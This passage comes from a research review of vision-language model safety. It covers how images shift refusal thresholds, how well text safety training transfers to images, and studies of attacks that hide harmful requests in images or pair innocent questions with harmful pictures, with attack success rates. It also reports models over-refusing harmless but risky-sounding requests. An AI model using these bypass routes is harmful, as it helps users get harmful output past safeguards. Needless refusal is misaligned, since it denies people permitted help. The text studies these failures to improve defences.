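Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, built training data for exactly this weakness. It includes 10,115 pairs in which the same request comes with two pictures, one that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe. Part of their training objective compares the pictures:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y; m, q) - r(y; m', q)\,]\big)$$

$q$ is the request, $y$ is a good reply to it with picture $m$, and $m'$ is the other picture. The function $r$ scores how strongly the model favours the reply, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours "Wait for the light to change" with the red light and not with the green one. A model can't reduce this loss by becoming more cautious in general.

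After this training, Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe answers rose from 91.2% to 98.8% on SIUO and from 77.8% to 98.6% on VLSU. Most of that improvement didn't depend on the paired pictures. When Wu and colleagues replaced the last stage of training with MM-RLHF, an existing set of preferred and rejected answers, the model reached 95.8% and 97.5%.

The scores are hard to believe. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe answers to 98.2% of SIUO before any of this training, or about three failures in 167 cases, but Xiao and colleagues collected 100 failures by the same model on the same benchmark. Wu and colleagues also report 80.1% safe answers for Qwen2-VL-7B on VLSBench, where Hu and colleagues found 13.8%. The teams must have counted very different things as safe. Targeted tuning probably helps, but near-perfect scores on such a lenient measure don't show that it has closed the gap.

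### A cause of its own, or a gap in training?

Nearly all of this evidence is also compatible with the view that limited safety training is to blame. On that view, the model didn't check the light because no training example had rewarded it for checking. The successful tuning is consistent with this explanation, but repairing a failure doesn't establish what caused it.

The attention experiment is the best reason to treat combined harm as a separate problem. It recovered about half of the missed hazards without teaching the models anything new, so in those cases the models could already detect the hazard and had what they needed to judge it, but failed to connect the two. *SEA-Guard* (2026) also suggests that safety examples with images aren't the only remedy. It trained a safety classifier for Southeast Asia without any image safety data, and the classifier still improved on MSSBench, where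 its smaller versions did particularly well on the household tasks.

But models learn in training which parts of a picture to attend to, so a missing connection may result from missing examples. In the pedestrian's case, the model may fail to combine the parts because its training had no examples of such combinations.

The two descriptions imply different results on harmless questions. "Will this sofa fit through the door?" also requires a model to relate a request to a picture, but a wrong answer does no harm. If models fail at such questions as often as they miss hazards of similar difficulty, the weakness is general and not specifically caused by safety training. If they handle the sofa well but the red light badly, safety training is the more likely cause. SSU-Bench's perception questions can't settle this, because the picture alone is enough to answer them.

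## Whether the request or the image decides refusal

If a user types a request for a fake sick note and attaches a plain white image, the image is irrelevant, so a model that refuses the text alone should also refuse it with the image. Researchers disagree about how far models behave this way. In August 2026, Li and colleagues at SB Intuitions concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that "whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Later that year, Zhang, Feng and colleagues called this conclusion incorrect in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*.

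The dispute matters to the view that images disturb safety behaviour, because such disturbance can explain few harmful answers if the wording of a request nearly always determines whether a model refuses. But if an empty image can change the outcome, the results of a text-only safety test may not hold once a user attaches a picture.

### Ten models and eight image conditions

Li and colleagues tested ten open-weight VLMs, six adapted and four natively multimodal, on 472 harmful requests from two older benchmarks. They sent every request under eight conditions: with no image, a blank image, visual noise, an ordinary photograph, a picture of the harmful subject, or an image of the request itself written out in one of three styles. They then ran the same conditions with an unrelated harmless question, and again with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the picture. GPT-4o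 judged whether each answer was a refusal.

The table gives refusal rates in percent for six of the ten models.

| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, blank image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Harmless question, no image | Harmless question, ordinary photo | Harmless question, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 |
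| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 6.1 | 37.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 2.4 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

There is strong evidence that refusal depends primarily on the request rather than the image. With the harmful requests, changing the image never shifted any model's refusal rate by more than 14 percentage points. Replacing the harmful request with a harmless question, with no image in either case, shifted it by at least 78 points.

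The picture seems to matter more when the question is harmless. An ordinary photograph raised refusals of harmless questions in all ten models, and in several of them a harmful picture raised refusals hardly any further, so most of the increase in those models had nothing to do with harm. Some answers may only have objected that the photograph didn't match the question, which a judge could count as over-refusal.

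With the neutral instruction, refusal rates ranged across models from 10% to 93% for harmful pictures and from 62% to 100% for images of the written-out request. InternVL3.5-8B, for instance, refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the written requests. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends on how much harmful wording the model can read in the image. This is plausible, but it also means that the image can determine whether a model refuses when the typed text shows no sign of harm.

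### Compact text safety, diffuse visual safety

Li and colleagues also looked for the neurons, meaning single numbers among a model's activations, that refusals rely on. For harmful text, they found between 48 and 130 per model, 88 on average, which is less than 0.01% of the total. For harmful pictures, they found between zero and nine per model. Those few seemed specific to the images used to find them, since they had no consistent effect on refusals of other images. Adapted and natively multimodal models showed the same contrast, so it isn't just a result of attaching an encoder to a finished language model.

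Directions in activation space showed a similar contrast. About five directions captured most of the measured effect for text, while the effect for pictures kept growing up to 50 directions. The text result is weak because in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the five directions accounted for only about five percentage points of refusals, a small part of the model's text safety. The neuron result is also limited, since the text neurons in Qwen3.5-9B seem to carry the stock wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

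An image could act through a compact mechanism for refusing text, so the existence of such a mechanism doesn't imply that images have little influence. Li and colleagues' results suggest that images do act this way. In most of the models, the neurons they had found with harmful text also supported refusals of the neutral instruction when only the picture was harmful.

### A blank image and two sets of requests

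Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open-weight VLMs. Five can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning, and testing these both ways gave 22 settings. The requests came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. Of these, 655 were harmful and 1,319 were harmless but sounded risky, such as a question about inventing a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. None mentioned an image. They sent each request both alone and with a plain white image, and Gemma-4-31B judged the answers.

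Unlike most earlier work on images and refusal, the experiment included harmless requests, so Zhang and colleagues could calculate each model's separation, $d'$, and refusal threshold, $c$. They used the same signal detection formulas that showed LLaVA-1.5 to have a higher threshold than its backbone.

The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm and that the model refuses when the evidence passes a threshold. The amounts for harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models act, defines the separation $d'$ as the distance between the curves in units of their spread. The threshold $c$ is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. Because the formulas break down at refusal rates of 0% and 100%, Zhang and colleagues add half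 a refusal to each count and one request to each total. They report the change in threshold with its sign reversed,

$$\Delta = -(c_{\text{image}} - c_{\text{text}})$$

so that a positive $\Delta$ means more refusals.

Their clearest example is the version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Zong and colleagues had retrained without the examples a classifier flagged as harmful. With text alone, it refused 61.8% of harmful requests and 20.9% of harmless ones, which correspond to 0.30 and −0.81 on the standard normal curve:

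$$d' = 0.30 - (-0.81) = 1.11 \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.81) \approx 0.25$$

With the blank image, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%:

$$d' = -0.54 - (-1.66) = 1.12 \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.54 - 1.66) = 1.10$$

The threshold rose by 0.85 while the separation did not change. The model became more willing to answer both sets of requests, but its refusals distinguished the two sets as well as before. Refusals of harmful requests fell by more than half, and someone who looked only at those requests might wrongly conclude that the image had hidden the harm.

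### Ten stricter, seven looser

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The largest change toward strictness was in Qwen3-VL-2B, which went from refusing 40.0% of harmless requests to 74.1%. In 14 settings, refusals changed clearly on both sets of requests, and in each of them, both sets changed in the same direction.

These results don't depend much on the judge. A second judge, Llama-3-70B, agreed with the first on 95.3% of answers and found a clear shift in 18 settings. The 16 shifts that were clear under both judges kept their direction. Correcting for testing 22 settings at once removes only one of the original 17 clear shifts.

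Separation also changed, falling clearly in eight settings and rising in three. Pixtral-12B is better described as having become worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, although Zhang and colleagues count it among the looser settings. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8%, while its refusal rate for harmless ones rose from 3.6% to 4.2%. Its $d'$ fell by 0.75, much more than the threshold moved.

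Other research partly supports the method. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used the same formulas on text models and found that a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer places before the conversation, mainly moves the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the theory's central assumption, that attempts to bias a judgement move the threshold and leave separation alone. Separation also clearly changed in 28 of 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where no rate was stuck near its limit, the threshold moved reliably every time and separation moved in three. The assumption is therefore a fair approximation when the rates are not near their limits.

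### Photographs and filler text

Because a blank white image is an unusual input, Zhang and colleagues also tested one fixed photograph and a rotating set of twenty. Both produced nearly the same shifts as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the blank-image shifts correlated at 0.97 with those from the single photograph and at 0.93 with those from the set of twenty. In the 15 settings that had a clear shift and were scored for this test, using smaller images, larger images or groups of four small images changed the size of the shift but never its direction.

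An image also makes the input longer, by 194 to 4,160 tokens in these tests. To test whether length alone caused the shift in threshold, the researchers replaced the image with neutral text of equal token length. In 11 of the 15 settings, this filler moved the threshold far less than the image did or moved it in the opposite direction. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far or further. Gemma-3-12B, for example, became even stricter with filler (0.85) than with a blank image (0.65). For Muse Glimmer, a cruder test with fixed-length filler also produced a larger shift than the image did.

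The figure of 17 settings overstates how often the experiment isolates the effect of an image. The firmer evidence comes from the 11 settings, still most of those tested, in which filler did not reproduce the shift.

The photographs were unrelated to the requests, which limits the conclusion that content doesn't matter. Li and colleagues' grid included related pictures, and their content made some difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.9% of harmful requests with an ordinary photograph and 76.9% with a picture of the harmful subject. Wei and colleagues had also found that pictures closer to the request weakened refusal more.

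### Where the image acts

In 19 of the 22 settings, the image came after the request. The models process their input from left to right, so the image can't alter the activations at the words of the request in these settings. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19. The image must therefore have acted through positions after the request, including the last one before the answer begins.

Zhang and colleagues tested the image's effect on refusal by stopping every later token position from attending to the image. Adding the image had raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of 100 harmless requests from 46 to 82, and blocking attention to it lowered them to 55. MiMo-VL-7B refuses fewer harmful requests when an image is present, and the same block raised its refusal rate on them from 67.9% to 96.0%, slightly above the text-only rate. Two LLaVA models moved part of the way back to their text-only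 rates.

They then took the average change that the image made to Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the last input position, and added it at the same position for requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65 out of 100, which is about half of the image's effect. A random change of the same size gave 39 refusals.

These tests partly favour Wei and colleagues' account, in which the model registers the harm but the link between registering it and refusing changes, over Zou and colleagues' account, in which the picture makes harmful requests look safer. When the image comes last, the model has already processed the request exactly as it would without an image. But the model could reassess how harmful the request is at later positions, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about that. The evidence also varies by model. In Kimi-VL and one of the LLaVA models, an internal signal that normally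 tracks refusal did not change while refusals rose.

### How much the two studies disagree

Six settings appear in both studies and can be compared directly. The table shows refusal rates in percent, first without an image and then with a blank one. Zhang and colleagues' figures for InternVL3.5-8B are for the model without reasoning.

| Model | Harmful requests (Li) | Harmful requests (Zhang) | Harmless requests (Zhang) |
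|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 → 98.5 | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 97.1 → 97.9 | 40.6 → 42.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 87.4 → 83.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning | 98.5 → 98.3 | 95.8 → 95.3 | 57.6 → 52.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 → 91.2 | 95.4 → 89.6 | 31.5 → 27.8 |

The two teams measured much the same thing on harmful requests, and their figures for Qwen3-VL-8B are almost identical. In both sets of figures, the blank image seems to make little difference to these requests. But the same image raised refusals of harmless requests that sound risky by 27 points, as the last column shows.

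The normal curve explains why. If a model refuses half of a set of requests, lowering its refusal threshold by 0.5 standard deviations raises that share to 69%. If it already refuses 97%, the same change raises the share only to 99%. Raising the threshold by the same amount would lower 97% to about 92%, so a refusal rate near 100% hides increases in strictness more than decreases.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests with refusal rates close to the maximum. From 992 candidates, they kept the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. They say that their conclusions apply to this kind of request. The sentence that Zhang and colleagues quote is missing its opening phrase, which limits the claim to a "high-consensus harmful-intent set".

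The choice of models also matters. Of the seven settings in which a blank image reduced refusals, only InternVL3.5-8B is in Li and colleagues' sample. They did test GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an older relative of another of the seven, and a blank image lowered its refusals from 79.2% to 71.8%. If they had tested more models of this kind, their table would probably have shown larger effects, even on plainly harmful requests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MiMo-VL-7B's refusals fell from 93.9% to 69.6% despite the high starting rate.

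Li and colleagues' data also show threshold shifts. Applying the formulas to their harmful requests and harmless questions gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.6 for Qwen3-VL-2B, 0.5 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.4 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Zhang and colleagues found 0.73 and 0.52 for the two Qwen models. The estimates from Li and colleagues' data are rough because the models refuse so few of the harmless questions, but their agreement with Zhang and colleagues' values supports them.

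Zhang and colleagues' figures support the word "primarily". $d'$ measures how far refusal moves when a harmful request replaces a harmless one, so it is on the same scale as $\Delta$. It ranges from 0.94 to 2.54 with text alone, while the largest shift from a blank image is 0.95. The request made more difference than the image in all 22 settings, even though the harmless requests were chosen to sound risky, which narrows the gap between the two sets of requests.

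The wording of a request is the main factor in whether a model refuses. An image can change the outcome when the wording leaves the model close to its refusal threshold, and users send many such requests. It is therefore too strong to call what Li and colleagues wrote "incorrect", though that would be fair for the stronger claim that images don't affect refusal.

### What sets the direction

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why an image makes some models stricter and others looser. A modality gap that only weakens refusals can't fully explain the results, because more settings became stricter than looser.

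Two of their LLaVA-1.5-7B models shifted in opposite directions. The cleaned version became looser by 0.85, while a second version, which had VLGuard's image safety examples mixed into its training, became stricter by 0.48. The models share an architecture and most of their training, so the safety examples are the most likely reason for the difference. A model often trained to refuse when an image is present may become more cautious with any image. That would fit the thin-coverage view, though adding examples can overcorrect, as the second version refused 71.9% of harmless requests with a blank image.

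Later training may also explain why the standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter by 0.52 while the version trained to reason became looser by 0.54. But training can't explain every such difference, because InternVL3.5-8B used the same weights in both modes and still became looser when it answered directly and slightly stricter when it reasoned first.

### Earlier results with unrelated pictures

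Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) noticed such mixed effects in *MULTITRUST*, a broad benchmark of trustworthiness. They gave 21 VLMs the openings of 80 texts likely to turn toxic and asked the models to continue each text. They supplied each opening alone, with unrelated images, and with an image generated to match it. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| Model | No image | Unrelated images | Related picture |
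|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.8 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
| CogVLM | 66.2 | 13.6 | 6.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 76.2 | 32.2 | 8.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (LLaMA-2) | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| ShareGPT4V | 28.8 | 50.8 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4V (closed) | 26.2 | 98.6 | 93.8 |

Among the 17 open models, unrelated images lowered refusals in ten and raised them in six, while related images lowered them in twelve and raised them in three. The two kinds of image had opposite effects on ShareGPT4V, which is further evidence that an image's content matters when it relates to the text. Images also changed the continuations. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 without an image to 0.61 with an unrelated one.

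MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2 both use LLaMA-2 as their backbone, but MiniGPT-4's developers kept it frozen. MultiTrust cites the difference between the models as evidence that multimodal training damages the backbone's safeguards. But the models differ in other ways, and freezing the backbone didn't always preserve MiniGPT-4's refusals. When asked to reveal personal information from earlier in a conversation, it refused every time when there was no image, 66.8% of the time with unrelated images and 24.0% of the time with related ones.

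The experiment used only 80 openings and no matched harmless ones, so it can't show whether these models' thresholds moved or their separation changed. Most of the models are also long out of date, and the balance between text and images can change quickly. When professional testers gave the same harmful prompts to two successive generations of four model families, the difference in results between text-only and image-and-text prompts changed between generations.

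### Image-led and text-led risk across languages

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures harmful answers instead of refusals. It divides 100,440 image-and-text pairs in ten languages by where most of the harm lies. In image-led pairs, the picture conveys the harm and the question sounds fairly innocent. In text-led pairs, the question is openly harmful and the picture is a related but harmless scene, such as an ordinary office for a question about fraud. The attack success rate, averaged over eleven open models, was 32.25% for image-led pairs and 47.18% for text-led ones.

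The two groups contain different requests, so this result does not establish that the text matters more. The judge also received only the question and the answer, so in the image-led group it may have missed harm that depended on what the picture showed.

A smaller test within the benchmark is more useful because it keeps the text fixed. Shi and colleagues ran the text-led questions on three models with no image, with visual noise and with the related picture. The table gives attack success rates in percent for English and Chinese.

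| Model | No image | Noise | Related picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 23.9 | 51.3 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 11.4 | 13.1 | 20.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 22.2 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| Average | 19.1 | 34.4 | 43.8 |

On average, noise alone produced more than half of the increase. It produced all of the increase for InternVL3.5-8B and very little of it for Llama-3.2. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' finding that merely including an image can matter and that the effects vary by model. But Shi and colleagues had rewritten many of the questions to refer to "the image", so part of the rise from the first column to the second may come from questions that made no sense without an image.

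For image-led pairs, harmful answers were slightly more common in English and Chinese (34.4%) than in the other eight languages (31.7%). For text-led pairs, they were less common in English and Chinese (44.1%) than in the others (47.9%). Shi and colleagues suggest that models are more able to give harmful answers to image-led pairs in English and Chinese because they understand pictures and the writing in them better in those languages. They also suggest that models have had less training in refusing harmful text in the other languages.

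Another of their results fits the first half of that explanation. Image-led attacks succeeded on average 21.2% of the time with pictures without writing, 35.5% with images of a few harmful keywords, and 40.1% with the two together. Writing makes an image's meaning easier to grasp. In Li and colleagues' tests, images of writing made models refuse more often, but those images contained a complete harmful request, which a model could recognise. A few keywords beside an innocent question may convey the harmful subject without triggering a refusal.

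Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL are exceptions to the average language pattern. Gemma-3 gave more harmful answers to text-led pairs in English and Chinese than in the other languages, while Qwen3-VL gave more in the other languages on both kinds of pair. Within the Qwen family, the second half of the explanation has better support. On text-led pairs, attacks succeeded more often in the other languages than in English and Chinese, and the gap grew from 2.5 points in Qwen2-VL to 7.0 in Qwen2.5-VL and 11.9 in Qwen3-VL, although overall attack success fell with each generation. The Qwen models became safer in every language tested, but they improved most in English and Chinese, for which safety examples are probably easiest to find.

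## Whether safety training on text carries over to images

Developers can also find text-only safety examples more easily than examples with images. They would hardly need the ones with images if training on text protected a VLM just as well against harmful pictures. But a model that learns from text alone to refuse requests for fake sick notes might still write one when the request is in a screenshot, or when a user uploads a doctor's letterhead and asks for "one of these".

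If safety training on text carried over fully to images, weak or lost safety tuning in the backbone would explain most harmful answers, and repairing it would prevent them. Poor transfer would point to another cause without identifying it. The model may never have been trained on harmful images, or an image may shift its internal state so that a working safeguard no longer applies. Restoring refusals without any training on images would favour the second explanation.

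### Unlearning harmful answers from text

An early result in favour of transfer comes from Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*. They applied unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using only text and changing only the backbone. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell(y_{\text{harm}}) + \ell(y_{\text{refuse}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{original}} \parallel P_{\text{current}})$$

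The loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns an answer a high probability, so the minus sign makes harmful answers less likely. The middle term rewards replies such as "I cannot assist with this". The last term measures how much the model's outputs on ordinary questions differ from the original model's.

On two sets of image-and-text requests designed to defeat safeguards, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set and from 37.5% to 1.8% on the other. For LLaVA-1.6, it fell to about 2% on both. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed. By contrast, Lee and colleagues' text-only preference tuning left the success rate of image-and-text attacks at 90.8%, though they used different tests.

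Unlearning may carry over better because it acts on the answer, which is text even when the input is an image. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found some support for this when they repeated the experiment on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, three VLMs that connect images to the backbone in different ways. They tested the models on images of written-out harmful requests. After text-only unlearning, these attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on all three. On LLaVA, the success rate fell from 86% to 1%, although the model's internal representations of harmful images hardly changed (0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical).

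Chakraborty and colleagues also concluded that including images in unlearning adds nothing, because a version trained on images and text still had attack success rates of 28.5% and 21.0%. But the harmful examples used to train it came from one small set in a single visual style. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to refuse a more varied set of image-and-text requests, the rates were 7.9% and 6.8%, although some of the variety came from the same source as one of the tests. They attribute this to the range of harms in the training data, which they think mattered more than whether it included images. The experiment therefore shows that text can be enough for these tests, but it doesn't establish that images add nothing.

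### How deep the unlearning goes

Balaji and colleagues then gave the unlearned models 90 images that presented harmful requests in more varied ways. Between 58% and 69% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, and a safety classifier judged 16% to 39% of them unsafe. Neither measure is reliable. Keyword matching counts garbled text, which unlearned models often produce, as compliance, and the classifier missed 74% of the unlearned models' answers that human annotators considered harmful. The true rates probably lie between the two sets of figures, still far above 5%.

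Balaji and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models respond without deleting the harmful knowledge. That fits the view that safety training suppresses abilities acquired in pretraining. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the models learned to refuse harmful requests only when they come in familiar forms.

Balaji and colleagues also tried the reverse, unlearning from images and testing on text. The share of unsafe answers to 72 typed requests fell from 36.1% to 13.9% for LLaVA and from 15.3% to 2.8% for InstructBLIP. Training only the vision encoder or the connecting module had no effect on answers to typed requests, and they infer that the backbone is the critical place to intervene. For a model like LLaVA, the lack of effect was inevitable, because typed requests never pass through the vision encoder or the connecting module.

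A safeguard can also reduce harmful answers by making replies shorter. *SGM* (2025) describes an experiment that dampened certain neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Choosing the neurons from text alone reduced harmful answers as much as choosing them from images and text together. However, 161 of 313 replies were shorter than 50 tokens with the text-only choice, compared with 3 when images were also used. A safeguard that works on images by shortening replies hasn't taught the model which images are harmful. Researchers need to test harmless images as well to find out whether the model has learned this.

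### Refusal directions from text

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, did include harmless images. They estimated a refusal direction from text alone, by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts that the model answered from the average for harmful prompts that it refused:

$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

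They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B to caption safe and unsafe images, and pushed each model's activations further along $d$ when those activations already pointed that way. The models refused more of the unsafe images, but often refused safe ones too, because almost any image gave a high reading along $d$.

Their remedy was to measure what images have in common and remove it. They gave each model a set of randomly coloured images with no recognisable content, averaged the activations, and subtracted that average from the activation for the real image:

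$$\hat{h} = h - \mu_{\text{neutral}}$$

After this re-centring, unsafe images tended to fall on the refusal side of zero and safe images on the other. D'Incà and colleagues tested the full method on five models. The table gives refusal rates in percent for the three models they also tested without re-centring.

| Model | Unsafe images, unmodified model | Unsafe images, re-centred | Safe images, re-centred | Unsafe images, not re-centred | Safe images, not re-centred |
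|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 1.3 | 26.4 | 4.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 10.3 | 72.8 | 63.9 |

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refuses nearly everything, and InternVL3.5's separation $d'$, calculated from its rates with the signal detection formula, is 0.25, compared with 1.80 with re-centring. The method seems to work better on these two models without re-centring only when judged on unsafe images alone.

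In the two other models, refusals of unsafe images rose from 14.2% to 78.5% (Qwen3-VL-8B) and from 22.9% to 51.1% (Qwen3.5-9B). The method also worked on unsafe videos with harmless prompts, raising Qwen3-VL's refusals from 28.8% to 88.2%, though InternVL3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%. It did little harm to most models' ordinary abilities, but Qwen3.5's accuracy on a test of university-level questions with images fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

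### What re-centring implies about the modality gap

Re-centring can't give a model new information about which images are harmful, because it subtracts the same vector from every image. The difference between an unsafe and a safe image along $d$ stays the same:

$$(h_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}) \cdot d - (h_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{neutral}}) \cdot d = (h_{\text{unsafe}} - h_{\text{safe}}) \cdot d$$

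The position of zero changes, and that position determines whether the method intervenes. The part of the modality gap that interferes with this direction therefore seems to be mostly a fixed offset shared by all images. The distinction between harmful and harmless images remained despite this offset. This agrees with the finding that a blank image often shifts a model's refusal threshold but leaves its ability to tell requests apart largely intact.

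It agrees less well with Zou and colleagues' account, in which an image makes harmful requests look safer, because images moved the activations in these newer models towards refusal. But the unmodified models refused at most 0.5% of safe images, so a high reading along the text direction evidently doesn't produce a refusal by itself.

That also limits what the study shows about training. Before the intervention, the five models refused between 0.2% and 22.9% of unsafe images, so their safety tuning had not carried over to captioning. The models contained a signal that separated unsafe images from safe ones, but it did not reliably lead to refusals without the intervention.

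### Harmful pictures and their captions

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compares text and images more directly, using 20,531 pictures containing things such as guns, blood and pornography. The researchers had a model caption each picture, then asked three VLMs to describe the harmful content of either the picture or its caption. They measured the defence success rate, which is the share of answers that a language-model judge classified as non-toxic.

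Across all three models and seven kinds of content, defence success rates were below 6% for pictures and 7% to 89% for captions. For guns, LLaVA-1.6's rate was 2.0% for pictures and 51.9% for captions, while Qwen-VL-Chat's was 5.7% for pictures and 86.9% for captions.

On captions, every model scored within three percentage points of its backbone. For this task, adaptation had not erased the text safeguards, but those safeguards hardly worked on images. The absolute rates are a poor measure of danger, since an accurate description of a cigarette is harmless. A caption that names a weapon may also be easier to recognise as harmful than a photograph with a weapon in one corner.

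Xu and colleagues argue that safety training carries over poorly to images because the models represent pictures and text differently. They identified the layers in which apologetic words such as "sorry" first gain the most probability, and found that pictures and their captions had quite different activations there. When they added the caption's average activation to every picture position, the models defended against more of the pictures, especially when it was added in those layers. The layers can therefore still produce a refusal, but the mismatch may not be what prevented one, because the added activations also gave the model information from the caption.

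Their training method, TGA, is better evidence. It trains a VLM to represent each picture much as it represents the picture's caption. TGA raised the defence success rate for guns to 30.8% without any safety tuning on images. The same backbone reached 52.5% on captions, so a good part of its text safety carried over. However, some of the improvement may have come from text, because TGA also gives the model a related caption from a database that includes 5,000 harmful texts. In a test without those captions, the model was still safer than LLaVA-1.5.

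*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compares fine-tuning on images, on text and on both. Fine-tuning on images gave the best protection in every model. The paper's explanation is that text training changes only the backbone and leaves the visual pathway unchanged. That can't be the whole reason, because Chakraborty and colleagues also changed only the backbone and still reduced harmful answers to images.

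### Written guidance and harmful words in an image

*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a written safety instruction works equally well for typed requests and for requests that appear as words in an image. The study used VLMs that write out their reasoning before they answer. The instruction stated that the prompt or image was harmful and that the model should refuse.

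The instruction lowered LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate from 55.6% to 0.0% for typed requests, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for requests contained in images. Failure to recognise harm can't fully explain the smaller drop, because the instruction already identified the input as harmful.

The comparison is somewhat biased against images because LLaVA-CoT received no image with the typed requests, and without one it doesn't use its usual reasoning mode. Two other models showed smaller gaps. With the instruction, R1-OneVision's rates were 25.3% for typed requests and 39.2% for images, and MiMo-VL-7B's were 2.0% and 21.0%. Each model received 100 requests, so R1-OneVision's gap of 13.9 points is barely larger than its margin of error. It is also unclear whether the instruction worked less well on images or images started from a higher rate, because the two models' rates for typed requests before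 the instruction aren't available.

Yousaf and colleagues then tried five other instructions on images, including one that told the model to treat words in an image as if the user had typed them. The best results were 25.2% for LLaVA-CoT and 22.9% for R1-OneVision, so wording made a difference but didn't close the gap.

These results are consistent with the success of unlearning on the same kind of image. Unlearning makes harmful answers less likely by changing the model's weights. An instruction changes only the input, so the model may still follow the request in the image instead. A model's response to an instruction is therefore weak evidence of how far safety training on text carries over to images.

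### Combined harm

When harm arises only from a picture and a request together, replacing the picture with a caption doesn't reliably help. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tried this on the 57 pairs where one word of the request decides whether it is safe. Their three models judged 42, 38 and 24 pairs correctly with captions, compared with 43, 39 and 28 with pictures. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) reports a similar result for everyday hazards: captions made two of three VLMs no safer and the third only slightly safer, perhaps because captions tend to omit the small details that make a scene dangerous.

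Captions helped less than we would expect if the main problem were that text safeguards can't process images. The models also appear to use much the same internal signal for text and images. The verdict directions that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues calculated from text pairs and from image pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.92. So a model may use the same safety verdict for both but still fail to connect the red light with the question about crossing.

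Text training might teach that connection if it described whole situations, for example by pairing "The light is red" with "Can I cross now?" *SEA-Guard* gives this some support, attributing its text-trained classifier's good results on household tasks to training data about everyday norms and customs, which resemble those tasks. But a classifier only labels requests, and no one seems to have tested whether such training also improves a VLM's answers.

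### Results by type of input

The studies seem to disagree partly because they tested different inputs. The table groups the main results by what the model received.

| Input | Safeguard from text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request written in an image | Unlearning (Balaji and colleagues) | Attack success below 5% in one style; 16–39% of answers judged unsafe in varied styles |
| Harmful request written in an image | Instruction in the prompt (Yousaf and colleagues) | Attack success of 21–52%, compared with 0–25% for typed requests |
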